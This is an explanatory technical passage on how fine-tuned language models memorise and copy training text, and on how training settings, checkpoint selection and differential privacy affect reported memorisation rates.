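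*TRAP* also proposes adding a penalty, but its penalty compares the model with one trained on the other half of the fine-tuning data. Both models learn patterns that occur in both halves, so the penalty has little effect on those patterns. Slack and Al Moubayed's penalty compares the model with the original one, so it can also discourage useful patterns that fine-tuning is meant to teach. In one test with 20 secrets among 2,000 examples, the *TRAP* penalty reduced memorisation to nearly the level of an untrained model and raised validation loss by only a few thousandths. The main drawback is that the finished model learns directly from only half the data.

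Lowering the learning rate is a simpler way to reduce memorisation. *TRAP* found that models trained at a higher rate had memorised more sensitive details than models trained at a lower rate to the same training loss.

### When more copying goes with better reasoning

So far, reducing copying has meant stopping training earlier and losing some performance. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) studied a task on which much longer training improved performance. They fine-tuned models on chains of thought, long written-out solutions that other models had produced for problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects.

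Every run had 51,200 weight updates, with one example per update. One run used 51,200 different examples once each, another used 1,600 examples 32 times each, and so on. Each row of the table below is therefore a separate training run with its own data, not a checkpoint from a single run.

Accuracy is the average over AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which are mathematics competitions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Training-token accuracy is the share of tokens in 200 training solutions that the model ranks first under teacher forcing. The copying column is calculated from training-token accuracy, since the study did not test copying.

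| Epochs | Different examples | Olmo3-7B training-token accuracy | Calculated copying of 50-token suffixes | Olmo3-7B accuracy | Qwen3-4B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | under 0.01% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 25,600 | 78.8% | under 0.01% | 22.6% | 16.2% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1% | 0.02% | 27.6% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% | 2% | 36.5% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% | 36% | 38.5% | 25.7% |
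| 32 | 1,600 | 100.0% | over 97% | 38.8% | 22.9% |
| 64 | 800 | 100.0% | over 97% | 38.9% | 18.7% |
| 128 | 400 | 100.0% | over 97% | 38.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B's accuracy rose from 17.2% after one epoch to 38.8% after 32. Validation loss also rose over the same range, so a developer who chose among these runs by validation loss would have rejected the most accurate ones.

A simple inference links token accuracy to copying. If a model ranks every token of a training solution first under teacher forcing, greedy decoding from the question will choose the same tokens and reproduce the whole solution.

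The reported 100.0% token accuracy is rounded, so it could be as low as 99.95%. At that accuracy, the model would get two or three tokens wrong on average in a 5,000-token solution, and greedy decoding might depart from the solution partway through. But if the model were given the true text up to some point, it would still reproduce the next 50 tokens about 98% of the time. This figure and the others in the copying column are the token accuracy raised to the power of 50. The calculation assumes that errors are spread evenly, but real errors tend to cluster, so the true copying rates at lower accuracies are probably higher.

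Most of Olmo3-7B's accuracy gain came before copying became widespread. Going from one epoch to eight raised accuracy by 19.3 points, while calculated copying reached only about 2%. Going from eight epochs to 32 added 2.3 points, and calculated copying rose to nearly 100%. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest adding epochs until token accuracy is close to perfect, which is reasonable if only performance matters. A developer who also wants to limit copying could stop at eight epochs and keep about nine-tenths of the gain.

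Full memorisation didn't help every model. Qwen3-4B was best at eight epochs, with a token accuracy of 96.1%, and had lost more than half of its accuracy by 128 epochs. Qwen3-8B peaked at 16 epochs and then declined more slowly. Runs with more epochs also used fewer examples, so the decline could come from the repetition, the smaller variety of examples, or both.

Much of the gain seems to come from learning to finish an answer. The researchers cut off each answer at 30,000 tokens, and an unfinished answer counted as wrong. On average, Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its answers after one epoch and 89% after 32. A separate breakdown for GPQA shows how much this matters:

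| Epochs | Answers finished | Correct, out of all answers | Correct, out of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

The share of correct answers tripled, but accuracy among finished answers hardly changed. This is only weak evidence that memorising the solutions made the model better at science, although its reasoning may still have improved if the one-epoch model finished mainly the easier questions. Teaching the model to finish its answers with less training might produce much of the same gain with less copying.

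Other studies support some repetition but not the idea that fewer examples are better. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three schedules of 640 updates each. Eight epochs on 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 48.0% for one epoch on about 20,000. Eight epochs on all 20,000, with larger batches, gave 66.0%. The extra variety helped, although this schedule also needed about eight times as much computation as either of the others.

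*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that larger fine-tuning sets cover more of the rarer ways to solve a problem, and that learning these helps a model with new tasks. The benefit of repetition also depends on the form of the data. *Zipping the Thought* (2026) studied shortened chains of thought. For the type called implicit, 64 epochs on 6,000 examples gave worse results than one epoch, but for another type they gave better results.

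### Why validation loss and usefulness can disagree

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a similar conflict for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. The first stage of training ran for 16 epochs on examples of good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The models started to overfit after one epoch, judged by validation loss, but further epochs improved their ratings from people and from a reward model, which is a separate model trained to predict those ratings.

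OpenAI therefore chose the checkpoint by its reward-model score on held-out prompts. It didn't report how much the overfitted models copied. Some prompts came from customers, and OpenAI removed personal information from them before training, which reduces the harm any copying could do.

*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) found the same pattern in models that carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. Validation loss was usually lowest within the first few epochs of a 50-epoch run, but the success rate could keep improving much later, even on tasks harder than those in training. The success rate also dropped sharply at some late checkpoints, so taking the last one would be risky.

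The two measures can disagree because validation loss measures how well a model predicts one particular answer. Suppose the held-out solution to a problem starts with "First", but an overfitted model gives that word a probability of only 0.01 and puts most of the rest on "Let". The loss on that token is 4.6, which is very high, yet a solution starting with "Let" may be just as correct. As a model becomes more confident in one good way of answering, its loss and its success rate can both rise.

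This also helps explain why choosing a checkpoint by task score reduced copying for Slack and Al Moubayed but would increase it for Kopiczko and colleagues. Many of Slack and Al Moubayed's tasks need only a label or a short answer, which the original model could often already give, so performance peaks early. A long solution takes more repetition because the model must also learn a format and when to stop. Whether task score is a safe way to choose a checkpoint therefore depends on how much the model still has to learn to do the task.

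### Do models have to memorise rare cases?

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) gives a theoretical argument that some memorisation is necessary for good performance. He considers a program that learns to label examples, such as photographs of birds. A few kinds of example, such as a particular species seen from a particular angle, are common in the data, and many others are rare.

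In a set of n examples, many of the rare kinds appear only once. Some of these have a true frequency of about one in n, so they are likely to turn up again in new data, and memorising the label of the single example will help. Others are so rare that memorising them is almost useless. One example of each isn't enough to distinguish the two groups, so the program has to memorise them all to avoid missing the useful ones.

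Feldman calculates how much a program's error increases when it doesn't fit examples that are the only ones of their kind. If there are 50,000 kinds, each with a frequency proportional to one divided by its rank, and the program learns from 50,000 examples, about 17% of those examples are the only ones of their kind. Each of these that the program fails to fit raises its expected error by at least 0.47/50,000. With ten possible labels, a program that fits none of these examples would have an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible error of around 15%.

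The argument applies when the program can't work out a rare label from the other examples, since memorisation otherwise brings little benefit. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites experiments on images and language that support the theory, but says it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets.

Memorising a label is also very different from reciting a text. A model can memorise that an odd-looking bird is a finch without being able to reproduce the photograph. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) is more relevant to language models. It proves that for some tasks, including a simplified version of next-token prediction, any nearly optimal model must store most of the information in its training examples, even details that are irrelevant to the task.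 But these tasks were specially constructed, and the stored information may not be extractable with a prompt.

More data can reduce the need to memorise. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) proved that for several simple classification problems, an accurate program has to memorise less information as the number of examples grows. In the *TRAP* experiments, models trained on more examples also memorised less about each one. A developer with a small fine-tuning set may therefore be able to reduce copying and improve performance by collecting more examples.

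The long-tail argument is mainly a reason to test checkpoints separately on rare cases. A checkpoint that copies less because it has learned less about unusual examples may have almost the same average score but be much worse at, say, diagnosing uncommon diseases. The argument doesn't show that a model must be able to recite patients' records to diagnose those diseases well.

### Setting a limit on copying

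One practical approach is to set a limit on copying, measure copying and task performance at every saved checkpoint, and choose the best performer within the limit. If the limit were 5% of 50-token suffixes, the best choice among the Olmo3-7B runs, based on the calculated rates, would be the eight-epoch run, with an accuracy of 36.5%. With no limit, any run of 16 or more epochs would be suitable, because their accuracies differ by only half a percentage point.

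A loose limit may be reasonable for that data, since another model wrote the solutions and copying them would probably harm nobody. But if a model is fine-tuned on medical records, reciting even one could be serious, so an average over all the text would be the wrong thing to limit. The developer would need to test the model on the sensitive details and compare the results with those for similar details it has never seen.

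A developer who can change the training method should do that before resorting to early stopping. For Pythia 12B, the stopping rule reduced copying by 12 percentage points and task performance by 8 points, while the n-gram penalty reduced copying by 15 percentage points and task performance by about 4 points. Stopping early is more useful when training has already finished and the developer can only choose among saved checkpoints.

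## How can the choice of checkpoint mislead a comparison between models?

The rule for choosing a checkpoint can determine which of two models appears to copy more. Models fit their training data at different speeds, so a rule such as "stop at the lowest validation loss" may select a checkpoint after two epochs for one model and after six for another.

### How a ranking reverses

The numbers in this table are invented. A small model, S, and a large one, L, train on the same poems, and the copying columns give each model's verse-level rates.

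| Epoch | S: training loss | S: validation loss | S: copying | L: training loss | L: validation loss | L: copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.40 | 1% | 2.6 | 3.00 | 2% |
| 4 | 2.6 | 3.20 | 2% | 2.0 | 3.10 | 5% |
| 6 | 2.2 | 3.10 | 4% | 1.4 | 3.35 | 9% |
| 8 | 1.8 | 3.15 | 6% | 1.0 | 3.70 | 12% |

Validation loss is lowest at epoch 6 for S and at epoch 2 for L. Researchers who use early stopping to choose each model's checkpoint will report 4% for S and 2% for L, and may conclude that the small model copies twice as much. If they instead train both models for six epochs, they will report 4% for S and 9% for L, and may conclude that the large model copies more than twice as much.

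All these rates are correct. L copies more than S at every epoch in the table, but it reaches its best validation loss before it has had much time to memorise the poems. A developer choosing which model to release would be right to prefer L at epoch 2, which copies less and predicts new text better. But this result is not evidence that large models memorise more slowly.

The result also depends on whether the researchers go back to the best checkpoint. With a patience of five epochs, S stops training after epoch 11 and L after epoch 7. Suppose S's copying rate keeps rising by one percentage point per epoch, and L's rate at epoch 7 is halfway between its rates at epochs 6 and 8.

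| Checkpoint tested | S | L |
|---|---|---|
| Best validation loss | 4% (epoch 6) | 2% (epoch 2) |
| Last one before training halted | 9% (epoch 11) | 10.5% (epoch 7) |
| Epoch 6 for both | 4% | 9% |

Keeping the last checkpoint again makes L's rate higher than S's, even when both models use the same stopping rule. Both train for five extra epochs, but L memorises more in each one. L's rate rises more than fivefold, while S's only slightly more than doubles, so the error doesn't cancel out in the comparison.

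### Four ways to choose the checkpoints

Each way of choosing checkpoints answers a different question about the models.

| Design | Question it answers | Result in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal epochs | Which model copies more after the same number of passes through the data? | L, by 9% to 4% at epoch 6 |
| Best validation loss | Which model copies more when each is at its best at predicting new text? | S, by 4% to 2% |
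| Equal training loss | Which model copies more when both fit the training text equally well on average? | Neither, with 2% each at a loss of 2.6 |
| The whole curve | How does copying grow during training, and does the ranking depend on the checkpoint? | L copies more at every epoch, but about as much as S at equal training loss |

Comparing models at the same epoch is a good way to study how model size affects copying after a fixed amount of exposure to the text. However, one model may still be underfitted at that epoch while another is badly overfitted. Their learning rates can also differ if the researchers planned runs of different lengths.

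Comparing models at their lowest validation loss is useful for choosing which one to release, but validation loss often changes little around its minimum. For S, it differs by only 0.05 between epochs 6 and 8, while copying rises from 4% to 6%. A small chance fluctuation could change which checkpoint has the lowest loss and raise the reported copying rate by half. Measuring copying at the neighbouring checkpoints would reveal this sensitivity.

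Comparing models at equal training loss helps separate the effect of size from the effect of a closer fit. In the example, L's faster fitting accounts for essentially all of the gap at equal epochs. Real models with the same average loss could still copy training passages at different rates if that loss is spread differently across the passages.

The losses also need to be in the same units. A model with a loss of 3.0 per token and an average of four characters per token has a loss of 0.75 per character. A character-level model with a loss of 0.9 per character appears far better, but it predicts the same text less well. Researchers should recompute training loss at the saved checkpoint, because the figure that training software displays is often an average over a period when the weights were still changing.

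Testing the whole curve covers the other three designs, provided that researchers record both losses at every checkpoint. Most of the extra work is generating and searching more text. For a study of 36 models with 1,000 quatrains each, testing ten checkpoints per model would require 360,000 quatrains, compared with 36,000 for one checkpoint per model. Testing only the best checkpoint, the last one and one from early in training would take less work and would still reveal a reversal like the one in the example.

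### Which poetry results survive

The poetry study by Chen and colleagues is closest to the second design, because they used early stopping, with a limit of 50 epochs for the general-purpose models. But they don't report when any model stopped, or whether they tested the best checkpoint or the last one.

The answer may be recoverable for some models. Two of the English ByGPT5 models, hgroener's *bygpt5_poetry_base_en_unc* and *bygpt5_poetry_base_en_con*, are on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Both folders include a trainer_state.json file, where Hugging Face's training software normally records the epoch and the validation losses.

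Models that stopped at different epochs may differ in how strongly the last batches affected their weights, as well as in how often they saw the poems. After a short warm-up, the learning rate fell along a cosine curve. If that schedule covered all 50 epochs, a model that stopped at epoch 10 would still have had about 93% of the peak learning rate, compared with 10% for one that stopped at epoch 40.

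Chen and colleagues trained the LLaMA models with low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights unchanged and learn a small correction to some of them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, an adapter of the size they used has about 131,000 weights to train, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. They also used 4-bit quantisation, which saves memory by rounding each stored weight to one of 16 levels.

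They applied these methods only to the LLaMA models, and the released files are consistent with this. hgroener's *gpt2_poetry_large_en_unc* is a complete model with 774 million 32-bit weights. For the ByGPT5 models, the saved state of the training algorithm is 1.11 GB, twice the size of the weights. That is the expected size if the algorithm was adjusting every weight, because it normally stores two extra numbers for each weight it trains.

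Without style labels, the German LLaMA models copied fewer verses than the German GPT2 models, even though the LLaMA models have at least nine times as many parameters. They may have copied less because they are newer or larger, or because their adapters limited how closely they could fit the poems. The adapters may also have slowed the fitting, since all the general-purpose models had the same peak learning rate. The study can't separate these explanations.

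The results don't support the conclusion that larger models memorise more, even among the models tested. The larger model copied more in 9 of 14 pairs, but this is weak evidence, since a fair coin would land heads at least 9 times in 14 tosses about 21% of the time. On average, the larger models copied 0.53 percentage points more in English but 0.26 points less in German.

This isn't good evidence that size has no effect, though. Larger models fitted the training documents faster in the FictionalQA experiments. If the same happened here, early stopping may have selected checkpoints of the larger poetry models after fewer epochs and hidden a real effect of size, as it does for L in the invented example.

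The evidence that the character-level ByGPT5 models copy less than GPT2 is much stronger. The smaller ByGPT5 model and the smaller GPT2 model are similar in size, at 140 million and 117 million parameters, and were trained with the same batch size, peak learning rate and patience. In the four comparisons between them, GPT2 copied between 2.7 and 10 times as many verses as ByGPT5.

Shorter lines can't fully explain the difference in copying. Without style labels, the larger German GPT2 model wrote 22.0 words per quatrain, about the same as the two ByGPT5 models (21.1 and 22.1), but copied more than five times as many verses. The earlier study by Belouadi and Eger also found that ByGPT5 copied less, although it trained every model for ten epochs and measured whole quatrains. The ranking therefore holds under two of the four designs.

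It is less clear that working with characters is the cause, because ByGPT5 also differs from GPT2 in its architecture and pre-training. Identical decoding settings can also affect models differently. For example, keeping only the 50 most probable options removes far more choices from a model with 50,000 tokens than from one with a few hundred characters. Word-level models don't always copy more, either. With style labels, the smaller LLaMA2 model copied about as few verses as ByGPT5 in both languages.

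Structured Adversary, a poetry-specific model, clearly had the lowest copying rate in English, with 4 copied verses out of 4,000, compared with 22 for the next-lowest model. DeepSpeare, another poetry-specific model, produced 33 copied verses in each language, while the ByGPT5 models with style labels produced 23–36. The differences between DeepSpeare and these ByGPT5 models are small enough to be due to chance, so the results don't support the claim that poetry-specific models generally copy less.

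They also don't show that designing a model for poetry reduces copying. DeepSpeare and Structured Adversary had no general language-model pre-training, and they trained on quatrains rearranged into artificial sonnets. The other models may have read some of the poems during pre-training. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such differences make it hard to isolate what affects the output.

In all 16 comparisons, the models trained with style labels copied less than their counterparts but also wrote longer quatrains. Longer verses are less likely to match a training verse by chance, and a model is less likely to reproduce one in full. The copying rate fell most for the smaller German LLaMA2 model, whose average quatrain also grew from 18.8 words to 24.2. Some of the reduction may therefore have come from the longer lines. Comparing verses of equal length would help to test this.

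### Equal privacy guarantees, unequal memorisation

Other training settings can also change how much a model memorises, even when a formal privacy guarantee makes models seem equivalent. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, fine-tuned language models with differential privacy. This guarantee limits how much adding or removing one training example can change the probability of any possible training result, to a factor of e^ε plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε therefore means stronger protection.

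Hu and colleagues varied the batch size (the number of examples per update), the number of updates and the learning rate. For each combination, they calculated how much random noise the training algorithm had to add to keep ε and δ the same. The learning rate isn't part of that calculation, so a developer can change it without changing the stated privacy guarantee.

One experiment used Llama 2 7B and fictional author profiles, each paraphrased several times. The researchers asked which genre each author wrote in and counted how often the answer contained the correct genre. They kept only models with at least 90% of the best improvement in held-out loss. With ε fixed at 8, some of these models revealed few of the genres and others more than 80%. Guessing can't explain this range, because all the models were asked the same questions.

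Higher learning rates, more updates and larger batches were all associated with more memorisation. The association was strongest for the learning rate, whose regression coefficient was about four times that of batch size for a small GPT-2 model trained on Enron emails. Memorisation varied much less between runs that differed only in random seed than between runs with different settings.

Models trained for the same number of epochs can still memorise different amounts. Hu and colleagues fixed the learning rate and the total number of examples processed, which is batch size times the number of updates. For a given dataset, this also fixes the number of epochs. Smaller batches with more updates led to more memorisation. A comparison at equal epochs therefore needs to match batch size and learning rate as well.

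Choosing checkpoints with matching validation loss wouldn't make the comparison reliable. In one set of audited models, memorisation had almost no correlation with performance on held-out text (−0.05). A developer who checked only validation loss could therefore judge two models equally good, even if one revealed far more of its training data.

This is consistent with the formal guarantee, which sets an upper limit on the influence of one example but doesn't predict how much a model will memorise. The effects may be larger or smaller in ordinary training, where the algorithm adds no noise. Hu and colleagues found a wider spread with full fine-tuning than with adapters, which is another reason to be cautious when comparing the LLaMA poetry models with GPT2.

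### What a reported rate should state

Readers need the following details to judge whether two memorisation rates are comparable:

- The unit tested, such as a verse or a 50-token suffix, and its average length.
- The rule for a match, including the similarity measure, the threshold and the text searched.
- The decoding rule, with any prompt, the temperature and the number of attempts.
- The checkpoint rule, the epoch it selected, and whether the tested weights come from the best checkpoint or the last one.
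- Training loss and validation loss at that checkpoint, per character if the models divide text into tokens differently.
- The number of epochs and how often passages recur in the data, along with the batch size, the learning rate and any use of adapters.
- The rate for comparable non-members, from the same test at the same checkpoint.
- The counts behind the rate and a confidence interval, such as 348 of 4,000 verses, with a 95% interval of about 7.8–9.6%. Verses from one quatrain may be related, so it is safer to calculate the interval by resampling whole quatrains.
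- The number of training runs with different random seeds, and the rate for each run.
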